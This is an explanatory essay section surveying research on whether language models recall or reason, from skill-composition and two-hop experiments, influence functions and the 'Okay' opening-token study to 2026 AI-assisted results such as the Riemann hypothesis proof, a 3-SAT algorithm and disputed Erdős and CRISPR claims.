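Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) used the same test in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* to find out whether small models could learn to combine skills. They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on texts that GPT-4 had written to show one, two or three skills. The training texts combined only literary and rhetorical skills, while the test combined others, such as logic and common sense.

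Before this training, the model succeeded on 4% of the test combinations of three skills. Training on texts with one skill raised the success rate only to 5%, although the model became much better at showing a single skill. Adding texts with two skills raised the rate to 25%, and adding texts with three raised it to 37%. The model therefore seems to have learned something about combining skills in general, beyond the skills themselves and the particular combinations it had seen.

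The skills in the test were not entirely new to the model, because the single-skill texts covered the whole list. Success with larger combinations also rose only modestly, from 1% to 9% with four skills and from 0% to 2% with five.

### Facts learned separately

Experimenters can regain some control over what a model has seen by inventing the parts it must combine. Hupkes and colleagues describe an early version that used small lookup tables. Suppose one table turns 00 into 11 and another turns 11 into 01. A network that has memorised both should be able to apply them in turn to 00 and get 01. In a 2018 study by Liška and colleagues, very few networks learned to do this, even though applying each table required only rote memory.

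Researchers can use invented facts in the same way with language models. Suppose a model learns from separate texts that Ada's husband is Tom and that Tom was born in Leeds. Answering the question "Where was Ada's husband born?" then takes two steps, or *hops*. A web page may state the answer for a famous couple, but Ada and Tom are invented, so the model has to connect the two facts itself.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports an experiment with four models, including GPT-4o. After further training, the models recalled individual facts perfectly. They also did well on new questions that required combining two of these facts if they could write out their reasoning, but did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately.

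A model that writes "Ada's husband is Tom" splits one hard question into two easy ones, because it can then read Tom's name in the text. If it doesn't write this step, it has to find the name in its internal representations and use it before answering. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which models often found the intermediate name but their later layers did not use it. It also cites studies in which such failures varied between subjects and settings, so it is unclear how reliably models can reason in several steps.

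Language models can fail to combine facts even when they don't have to recall them. In an experiment in *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt contained all the facts needed. It gave the birth years of three people. It then named three more people, said who in the first group each shared a birth year with, and asked when one of these three was born. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time, and no model reliably did better, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text.

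These results show that knowing each part does not guarantee being able to combine them, and that the same model can pass or fail depending on whether it may write out the steps. They do not show what today's largest models can do, since the models tested were either small or from 2024. Models can still sometimes take several steps without writing them out. In Liu and colleagues' tests with altered numbers, a 32-billion-parameter model solved many school maths problems that way.

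### Red cars and small elephants

Dhar and colleagues compared what models answer with what their internal representations contain. They used three tasks about adjectives and nouns:

- *AddOne* asks whether a sentence still follows when an adjective is removed. A runner who set a new record set a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief.
- *PLANE* asks about broader categories. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
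- *CompComb* uses compound words. A trenchcoat is a coat, but a turncoat is not.

Dhar and colleagues tested four families of models, each in a base version, a version trained to follow instructions and a larger version. Accuracy varied erratically between versions. On AddOne, the base version of Llama-2-7B scored 78% and the instruction-tuned version 18%. On CompComb, Gemma 2 scored 77% with 2 billion parameters but 45% with 9 billion. Yet simple probes recovered the right answers from the models' representations at above-chance rates, which varied much less between versions. The researchers conclude that the models encode how the words combine but do not consistently use that information.

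Some of the poor results on PLANE may instead reflect a tendency to answer yes or no regardless of the question, and so reveal little about whether the model can combine meanings. Five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33%. On the measure Dhar and colleagues used, a model that gives the same answer to every question gets that score if half the correct answers are yes.

The probe results are also weaker evidence than they seem. A probe trained on AddOne could do fairly well by recognising adjectives such as "alleged", without any information about how the adjective changes the noun. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the models use the information the probes detected. The models are also fairly old and have at most 14 billion parameters.

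### Is systematic behaviour enough?

The gap between answers and representations matters for an older dispute. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that people who understand "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John", a property they called *systematicity*. Someone who had only memorised whole English sentences from a phrasebook might understand one but not the other. As Vegner and colleagues explain the argument, the mind must build both thoughts from the same parts, with each word contributing roughly the same meaning to both. Fodor and Pylyshyn made exceptions for idioms, but thought systematicity was very unlikely to emerge in a system that didn't combine parts this way.

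Most tests of networks measure only behaviour. Vegner and colleagues object that good behaviour is evidence of structure only if a model could not produce it without that structure. They compare this with experiments in which animals learned to pick out pairs of matching objects. Some of the animals were responding to how varied the objects were, without comparing them.

In 1994, Robert Hadley proposed a distinction between weak and strong systematicity. A learner with *weak systematicity* can handle new combinations only if each word keeps a grammatical position it has had before. After hearing "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", such a learner can understand "Mary loves John". A frame with two slots, "X loves Y", would be enough for this. A learner with *strong systematicity* can also handle a word in a new position, such as a noun heard only as a subject that now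 appears as an object. A model could pass many tests of "new combinations" by filling frames, although SCAN's "jump" test is stricter.

A model's failure on a test can be misleading too. When researchers removed irrelevant symbols and other quirks from the required answers in a test called COGS, without changing what the answers meant, the same models did much better on parts of the test.

Hupkes and colleagues argue that any model that handles new sequences must have learned some parts and some way of combining them. They therefore think it is more useful to ask whether these are the parts and rules we expect than whether the network is systematic at all. Someone who only needs correct answers might say the internal structure doesn't matter.

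That is reasonable for the cases someone has tested, but a good record can hide a faulty method. Vegner and colleagues describe a model trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan that predicted turns extremely well. When researchers forced it off its chosen route, it often failed to find a valid way to the destination because it had learned roads that do not exist. The detours were also a behavioural test, and a better one, but nobody can try every detour. Knowing how a model represents the streets would help to predict where it will fail.

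Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, recommends combining controlled training with experiments that change a model's internal states. These experiments are important because a suitable representation does not by itself enable a model to handle new kinds of combination. Vegner and colleagues cite a study in which a transformer correctly inferred the hidden factors behind a task, and researchers could read them from its internal states. The transformer still failed on new kinds of combination until the researchers added a second network that took those factors as input.

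## Where does a model's reasoning come from?

An answer's wording and score are indirect evidence of how a model produced it. Researchers can get more direct evidence by tracing the answer to the training documents that made it more likely, or by looking inside the model for separate mechanisms of recall and reasoning.

### Tracing answers to documents

Training models with and without a document, as Zhang and colleagues did, would cost far too much with large models. *Influence functions* instead estimate the document's effect from the finished model. Researchers calculate how the model's parameters would have shifted if the document had counted slightly more in training, and how that shift would have changed the probability of the answer:

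influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

Here ∇L is the rate at which the model's error on the document changes as each parameter changes, and ∇f is the same rate for the log-probability of the answer. H measures how sharply the error on the training data as a whole rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Suppose a model has one parameter, and raising it lowers the error on the document at a rate of 2 (∇L = −2) and raises the log-probability of the answer at a rate of 3 (∇f = 3). If H is 4, the influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5, which is positive, so the document made the answer more likely.

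Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this to two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved doing arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line between two points, or solving an equation for x. Ranking all the training data for a single question would take about as much computing as training the model did, so they ranked a sample of 5 million passages.

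They then looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential passages. For the smaller model, they found it for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The mathematical figures were low even though the search also counted an answer as found when its steps appeared in separate passages, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another.

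The influential passages for the mathematical questions often showed how to do the calculation. For the larger model, a formula or program for finding a slope appeared among the top 100 passages for each of the 20 slope questions. One was JavaScript code that divides the difference in y by the difference in x. A passage that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, although the numbers were different. Factual questions mostly had no influential passages in common.

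This suggests that the models were using a familiar method, which extraction tests cannot detect.

The absence of answers from the top 500 is more informative for arithmetic than for slopes and equations. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found answers to individual steps elsewhere in the sample, so the model could have relied on them but apparently did not. For slopes and equations, they found answers to only three steps outside the top 500, so answers may be missing from the top 500 mainly because the sample contained so few.

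The sample might also have missed rare but highly influential documents. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the passages they found were so relevant. They also tried questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, and these mostly did not share influential passages.

Influence scores are approximations, and these don't capture anything the models learned in post-training. But in a practical check that supported the method, removing the highest-scoring documents from a model's fine-tuning data reduced its accuracy more than removing the same number at random. Later work also suggests that models can learn procedures separately from facts. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training a model on abstract procedural data helps it learn from language, code and mathematics afterwards.

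### Two tokens that nearly double a score

Retraining a model on edited data tests cause more directly than an influence score does. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) used this method to find out why the first few tokens of a response affect the rest so strongly.

They worked mainly with the base model OLMo-3 7B and MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They listed 20 openings that the model was already likely to write, and with each one they had the model answer each of 30 other problems 16 times. They chose the opening that gave the most consistent answers, which did not require knowing the correct ones. It was a full stop and a blank line, followed by "Okay", with the full stop included because the prompt ended without one.

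When Wang and colleagues supplied these two tokens and let the model write the rest, its accuracy rose from 42% to 78%. That compares with 75% for a version trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes its successful responses more likely. In a larger model, Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, which was also its accuracy after reinforcement learning.

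The table shows the effect of various openings on OLMo-3 7B, from a smaller run with four attempts at each problem.

| Start of the response | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Chosen by the model | 42% |
| Full stop, blank line, "Okay" | 77% |
| Full stop, blank line | 77% |
| "Okay" | 75% |
| Full stop, blank line, "To" | 57% |
| Full stop, blank line, a random token | 33–47% |
| Full stop, blank line, "Answer" | 17% |

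The blank line works without "Okay" because the model nearly always writes "Okay" next. In one problem, 834 pupils, two-thirds of the school, take music, and the task is to find the total number of pupils. After "Answer", the model immediately wrote 1002. After "Okay", it restated the problem, set up the fraction and correctly found 1251.

The model also wrote more after "Okay", an average of 6,700 tokens instead of 4,800, so the extra length might explain the improvement. Three comparisons suggest that it is not the main reason:

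- All ten random openings that Wang and colleagues tried also made responses longer, but none raised accuracy above 47%.
- When they cut all the responses off at the same length, those starting with "Okay" did better at every limit from 1,000 tokens upwards.
- Taking the most common of several ordinary answers matched a single "Okay" response only with nine answers, which used 6.7 times as many tokens.

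Reinforcement learning seems to have worked largely by making the useful opening more common. It raised the probability of the two tokens from 14% to 65%. The base model got 78% right when it continued openings written by the trained model, while the trained model got only 44% right when it continued the base model's openings.

The base model could already solve most of the problems occasionally. Given 16 attempts at each problem, it solved 94% of the problems without help and 95% with the opening supplied. The opening therefore mostly helped the model use an existing ability more reliably.

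### Teaching a model to reason after "Chicken"

In OLMo-3's *mid-training* data, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces began with "okay", a word with no obvious connection to mathematics. These traces are worked solutions written by other models, and mid-training is a late stage of text prediction on specially selected data. To test whether this association gave the word its effect, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the data and repeated the mid-training.

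They also made a second edited version, in which "Okay" led to something other than reasoning. Starting from the "chicken" data, they replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," at the start of paragraphs in short question-and-answer texts. All three models started from the same partly trained model and were trained on the data in the same order. The table shows the models' accuracy on MATH-500.

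| Opening word, after a blank line | Original data | "Okay" became "chicken" | "Question:" also became "Okay," |
|---|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| "Hmm" | 30.4% | 37.5% | 40.2% |

These scores are lower than the earlier ones because the models had a tenth of the usual mid-training and a shorter limit on answer length. With the full 100 billion tokens of mid-training, the same change raised accuracy after "Chicken" from 18.2% to 76.9%.

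One problem was to factorise ab + 5b + 2a + 10. Given the opening "Chicken", the model trained on the original data invented a problem about chicken nuggets sold in sets of 6, 9 or 12. The model trained on the "chicken" data wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved it. This model still completed "A chicken is a" with a description of a bird.

"Okay" still improved accuracy after Wang and colleagues removed it from the mid-training data. It had already done so before mid-training began, so the model must have learned some of the association from earlier text. Removing the word did reduce the probability that the model would start with "Okay" by itself, from 15% to about 1 in 2 million. Only the second edit, which gave the word a new association, eliminated its effect on accuracy. After "Okay", that model ignored the factorising problem and wrote an unrelated question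 about solving an equation.

With the original data, "Hmm" worked about as well as "Okay" even though it opened only 13 of the nearly 150,000 traces, so how often a word opens traces cannot fully explain its effect. The model may treat the two words as similar, or may have learned from other text that people say "Hmm" before they think aloud. The first edit also raised accuracy when no opening was supplied, but Wang and colleagues do not establish why.

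Instructions can work in a similar way. After the researchers changed "step by step" to "duck duck goose" in the training data, the instruction "Think duck duck goose" raised accuracy to 16.5%, up from 6.4% before the change. "Think step by step" scored 14.9% with the same model. All these scores are low, but the instruction evidently did not have to describe reasoning to improve accuracy.

The effect depends on the context and the model. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the third or any later paragraph of a response lowered accuracy. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, and the usual one added only 1.6 points to a fully post-trained version of OLMo-3 7B. They also note that more complex post-training may teach abilities that no opening could bring out.

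### A formula before the reasoning

"Okay, let's see" is formulaic in much the same sense as the stock phrases in an exam essay. It is common, nearly fixed and suitable for almost any problem. The text after it is specific to the problem, and the model needs to work through that text to benefit. A stock phrase at the start of a solution is therefore little evidence that the model recalled the solution itself. Under Wray and Pegg's marking rule, an examiner would credit the model for choosing a useful phrase and judge the rest separately.

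The rest of the response may still not be new. The model learned to reason after "Okay" from traces of worked solutions, so it could be applying a familiar method or filling in a frame. It could even be recalling a solution to the same problem, since MATH-500 comes from a public benchmark. Wang and colleagues compared different openings on the same problems, which shows how an opening changes the response but not which level of reuse it involves.

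### One direction for recall and reasoning

Some researchers have looked for a difference between recall and reasoning in the model's internal states. They treat each representation as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its numbers. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, propose that a single direction in this space separates the two. They calculated it as:

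r = average representation of reasoning questions − average representation of memory questions

For example, if the averages were (5, 1) and (1, 3), the direction would be (4, −2). The further a question's representation lies along this direction, the more the question is like a typical reasoning question.

One study tested four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each question in a large set of exam questions needed, and the researchers used the ratings to sort the questions into a reasoning group and a memory group. They added school maths problems to the reasoning group and two sets of factual questions to the memory group. In each model, one direction in its activations separated the two groups across subjects and languages. The questions' positions along this direction closely followed GPT-4o's ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.84 in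 Llama-3-8B. Programming tasks, which need both memory and reasoning, fell near the boundary.

To test whether the direction affects the answers, Hong and colleagues added a multiple of r to the model's representations:

h′ = h + α · r

A positive α pushes the model towards reasoning and a negative α towards recall. Accuracy rose in 22 of 24 comparisons, by 0.8 to 15.5 percentage points, when the model was pushed towards reasoning on reasoning questions and towards recall on recall questions. For example, Llama-3-8B first answered that a sound wave with four times the frequency travels at a quarter of the speed. After a push towards recall, it correctly said that the speed stays the same.

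The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the labels to decide which way to push and tuned the strength on similar questions. In a further test, they chose 184 questions that the model had answered wrongly and whose positions did not match their labels. Pushing them the other way raised accuracy from 0% to 21%, but accuracy could not have fallen because it started at zero.

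Hong and colleagues also pushed the models away from reasoning on GSM8K and on GSM-Symbolic, a version of GSM8K with changed names and numbers. Accuracy fell more on GSM-Symbolic, and a slight push even raised it on GSM8K. They suggest that the models had seen GSM8K in training and partly relied on memory. This is plausible, but Długosz and colleagues found that the GSM-Symbolic questions also have larger numbers, so anything that disrupts a model might lower its accuracy more on those questions.

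A more basic problem is that the labels describe the questions, not what the model did. A model can recall the answer to a maths problem, or work out a historical date from other facts. The two kinds of question also use different words. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, looked for the same kind of direction in Qwen3-0.6B, using 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. One direction separated them almost perfectly, but a simple program that used only the words in the questions also classified 96% of them correctly. The direction might partly reflect this difference in vocabulary.

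Nabi also compared the model with a version that had been through reinforcement learning on school maths, and found that the direction had changed substantially, so it is not a permanent feature of the model. The average *cosine* between the two versions' directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles, was 0.45 across the layers, equivalent to an angle of about 63 degrees. A direction recalculated for the trained model still separated the questions almost perfectly, so the model still contained the information but represented it along a different direction. Nabi studied only one very small model and did not test whether either direction affects the answers. But anyone who wants to use such a direction to monitor a model should recalculate it after further training.

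### Removing recitation from the weights

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, changed the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) instead of its representations. The *loss* measures how badly a model predicts a text, and its *curvature* measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a given direction. Earlier work had linked memorised texts with high curvature, since a small change to certain weights can spoil an exact recitation.

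Averaging over many texts reverses this pattern. Suppose direction A has a curvature of 50 for one memorised text in 1,000 and zero for the rest, while direction B has a curvature of 1 for every text. The average curvature is then 0.05 for A and 1 for B. Directions with low average curvature are therefore more likely to serve a few particular texts, while those with high average curvature are more likely to serve the model's general abilities.

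Merullo and colleagues split weight matrices in OLMo 2 7B into components, each linking a direction in the layer's input to one in its output. They estimated each component's curvature by multiplying a value for its input direction by a value for its output direction. Starting with the highest curvature, they kept components until their combined curvature reached 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. If the input values were 3 and 1 and the output values 2 and 1, the four components would have curvatures of 6, 3, 2 and 1. The total is 12, so they would keep the first two.

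Making this edit in three of the model's layers reduced exact recitation from 99.9% to 3.4% on training passages the model had recited almost perfectly. On a separate set of memorised historical quotations, exact recitation fell to 16.1%. After a rival method, which needs examples of memorised text to train on, the model still recited 60% of those quotations.

The edit also damaged other abilities. The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept.

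| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its recall of facts generally declined more for rarer kinds. Accuracy fell by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives but hardly changed on countries' largest cities.

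The damage to arithmetic could be very specific. In one school problem, three towns have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model worked out each number correctly, in the same words as the original model, but added them up to 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised sums as facts, or may calculate them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. The edit would damage arithmetic in either case, so it does not show which explanation is right.

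The results also partly reflect how easily errors spoil each task. One wrong token ruins an exact recitation, while a model can often choose the right answer to a logic question despite some damage. But when Merullo and colleagues also accepted recitations that were about three-quarters correct, the success rate on the training passages was still only 8.8%. The evidence from brain damage was more convincing because different injuries had opposite effects. A comparable result here would need another edit that damaged logical reasoning and left recitation intact.

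The two studies also classify school mathematics differently. Hong and colleagues count it as reasoning, but in the other study the weight edit damages it more than it damages memory for facts. Both could be right, because in the sheep problem the plan survived the edit and the final addition did not. A model may use different mechanisms for different steps of the same solution, so a single label of "recalled" or "reasoned" may not fit the whole answer.

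## What do AI's new research results show?

Unsolved problems are a good test of whether a model can do more than recall. If nobody has solved a problem, no training text contains the solution, so researchers don't need to estimate how rare a combination is, as Yu and colleagues had to. In 2026, AI systems solved several problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

When people announce that a model has discovered something, they may be making three separate claims: that the result is new, that the method is new, and that the model supplied the decisive steps. A new theorem may follow from a well-known method, and a person may have had the idea that made the proof possible.

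### The Riemann hypothesis

The *Riemann hypothesis*, which dates from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates that there are about 78,628 primes below a million. There are actually 78,498, so the estimate is off by 130. The hypothesis implies that the error for numbers up to x never grows much faster than √x, which is 1,000 in this case. It is usually stated in terms of the *zeta function*, which begins as a sum:

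ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers and ask where it equals zero. The hypothesis is that all these zeros, apart from a well-understood set, lie on the line where the real part of s is 1/2.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude, without a paper to explain it. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

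The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Volunteers had checked four things:

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, the public library of Lean mathematics, where experts had examined it.
- The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people reported that it does.
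- The theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib, which two independent programs confirmed.
- The logic is valid. Several separately written checkers accepted it, including two that come with a proof that they cannot accept a false one.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also reports that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the result is not assumed as an extra axiom.

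A memorised proof would pass these checks as easily as an original one, but there was no known proof to memorise. The closest candidate was a draft of about 940 pages that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and shared with other mathematicians months earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes it as a distinct attempt that is far from ready and has a number of problems. It could not have supplied a finished proof, so the result is new.

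### Who supplied the steps?

In an announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of a method Sergei Stepanov developed in the 1960s. Stepanov's method applies to an easier version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. It puts an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has five at every solution, there can be at most 20 solutions.

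Mathematicians find the number of repeats, called the *multiplicity*, by differentiating the polynomial. Whole numbers cannot be differentiated, so the method does not carry over directly. Alpöge thought of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to a corresponding situation for the real problem. They then considered chaining *theta lifts*, a known operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another, with each lift standing in for some multiplicity. Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts for primes up to X, or about 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

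Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and some of the later steps used mathematics that Alpöge had not mastered. The timeline begins on 6 October, when OpenAI published a related argument among hundreds of AI-generated results, and ends on 16 November. One of the starting points may therefore have come from an OpenAI model.

Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have found the proof alone. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also says that this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seems to have needed an expert guide. This view has some indirect support, since Anthropic had asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis earlier in 2026 and Claude produced a new result about the zeta function instead. But the model may have improved since then. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on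 RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) suspects that both Alpöge's skill and access to better models and more computing power played a part, but does not know how much each mattered.

According to Alpöge, a person chose the approach and Claude supplied some of the decisive steps. Nobody has rerun the project without Alpöge, so we can't tell whether Claude would eventually have found the approach unaided.

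### Known tools in a new combination

According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The early evidence points towards a new connection.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate shows that, over certain ranges arbitrarily far along the number line, a weighted count of primes never exceeds its expected value by much more than √x. A zero to the right of the critical line would affect the count in a way that this bound rules out. Zeros come in mirror-image pairs across the critical line, so there can be none to the left either. Most of what is new must therefore be in the estimate, which combines the long chain of theta lifts with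 other existing tools of number theory.

Specialists' first impressions agree with this. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) thought the proof appeared to use the full power of modern work in two large areas, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

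In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador tried to measure this breadth by sorting the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered the equivalent of 12 fields, the most of the five, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. These figures are rough, because Zador is not a mathematician and a program sorted the steps by the names of files and results. Zador also writes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the Riemann proof needed no new kind of mathematics.

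That judgement is provisional because hardly anyone understands the proof yet. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein's draft 265-page guide lists the published results the proof uses, but it still reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Five days after the announcement, a team at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Either version could still contain a new idea that nobody has noticed.

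A method is easier to judge when someone can explain it. In September 2026, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved, with significant help from AI, that certain fluid equations can break down in finite time if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. After Buckmaster explained the main ideas by phone, Tao (2026) could identify the approach as one developed by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The proof extended their method to reach a new result.

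The Riemann proof is a new combination of known tools, not a recitation, so among the four levels of reuse it belongs with the bat-and-ball puzzle in base eight. Most human proofs also rely on earlier theorems. Quanta reports that the mathematician Tim Gowers made a similar point about the *unit distance conjecture*, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's model disproved it in May 2026 using "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but Gowers did not think any human should get credit for the solution.

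### An algorithm that was not supposed to exist

A result from October 2026 is better evidence of what a model can do alone. *3-SAT* is a logic problem with n switches and a list of conditions. Each condition gives required positions for three switches and is met if at least one of them is in its required position. The task is to find out whether some setting of the switches meets every condition. With 100 switches there are 2¹⁰⁰ settings, or about 10³⁰. There were already faster methods than trying every setting, but according to the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, the time needed still had to grow exponentially with n.

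Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) refuted this with a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. If the exponent were √n, which is only an illustration and not the actual figure, 100 switches would take about 2¹⁰, or 1,024, steps. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI released its own refutation ten days later, so Claude could not have learned the answer from it.

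Many published results assumed that no such algorithm existed, so the training text would, if anything, have steered the model away from finding one. In that respect the problem resembles a familiar question altered so that the remembered answer is wrong. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). This suggests the main ideas were close to ones specialists already knew, though people can also simplify a truly new method once they have seen it.

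### Problems that were already solved

Some results announced earlier turned out to come from recall or search. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects more than a thousand problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive, Kevin Weil, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, and Weil deleted the post.

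Finding forgotten papers is useful, but all three claims about novelty failed. The episode also shows that a list of open problems is only as reliable as the literature search behind it.

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers ran an AI system on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open, and experts checked the promising answers for correctness and novelty. The study settled 13 of the problems, but eight of these already had solutions in the literature. The other five solutions were "seemingly novel". Feng and colleagues also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data with no citation or other sign of its source.

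Tao keeps a public list that classifies AI solutions to Erdős problems partly by whether anyone has found a comparable solution in the literature. These classifications can change. When GPT-5.2 Pro solved problem 281 in January 2026, nobody knew of an earlier solution. A contributor to Bloom's site then noticed that the answer followed from two theorems that had been known for decades. The model's proof took a different route, so it may still have been original even though the result was less new than it had seemed.

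A literature search can show that a result is old, but failing to find the result does not prove that it is new. A failed search is better evidence of novelty for a problem like the Riemann hypothesis, because specialists would almost certainly have noticed an earlier proof. An obscure problem may already have a solution in a paper on another subject that uses different terminology.

### A discovery that someone had already made

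A search of published work also misses unpublished results. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system similar to CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN reported the dispute in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026).

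Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

If Anthropic's reply is correct, the model did not memorise the finding from those conversations. The Copenhagen team could still have made the discovery first, in which case Claude's finding would be independent but not new. Mestre's suspicion is about a separate question, whether the model or the people guiding it supplied the decisive steps. A record of the instructions people gave the agents would help settle that, but information about the training data would not.

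### Questions with sealed answers

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using questions whose answers they have found but not published. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians did this in *First Proof*. They posted ten questions from their own research, each of which they had already answered with a proof of about five pages or less. They encrypted the answers so that models could not find them online, and released the key about a week later to give AI developers time to try the questions.

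In the organisers' own tests, publicly available models solved two of the ten problems. The developers did better with their own systems. Google DeepMind reported that its system Aletheia solved six, based on the majority view of the experts it consulted, who disagreed about one of the six. OpenAI at first thought six of its answers were probably correct, but withdrew one after further review.

Sealing the answers did not guarantee that they were new. For one question that the public models solved, a proof almost identical to the sealed answer turned out to exist already. A sketch of another answer had been on an organiser's website, but the models could not complete it. The design also did not control how much help people gave. OpenAI's staff supplied no mathematical ideas, but they asked for more detail on some proofs, passed answers between models for checking and chose the best of several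 attempts.

Ten questions are too few to measure a success rate precisely, and these results are from much older models than the one that proved the Riemann hypothesis. But the design fixes the questions in advance, so failures count as well as successes, whereas announcements of solved open problems usually leave the failures out. Persiflage (2026), in *OpenAI, updated*, repeats an unverified rumour that OpenAI tried about 500 problems to get ten solutions that it published in August. That would be a success rate of 2%, but the number of attempts is not public.

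### What one proof can refute

The Riemann proof and the 3-SAT algorithm are counterexamples to the claim that models only recite, and the original security research that models have done in tests may provide more. Because the claim covers every answer, a single counterexample is enough to refute it.

The proof of a famous theorem shows that a system can produce something new under particular conditions, which in this case included weeks of work with an expert and a program that could check every step. Such results do not show how often a model recalls its answers to everyday questions. A model that recalls 900 of its answers to 1,000 ordinary questions and works out the other 100 could prove the theorem, and so could a model that recalls 100 and works out 900.

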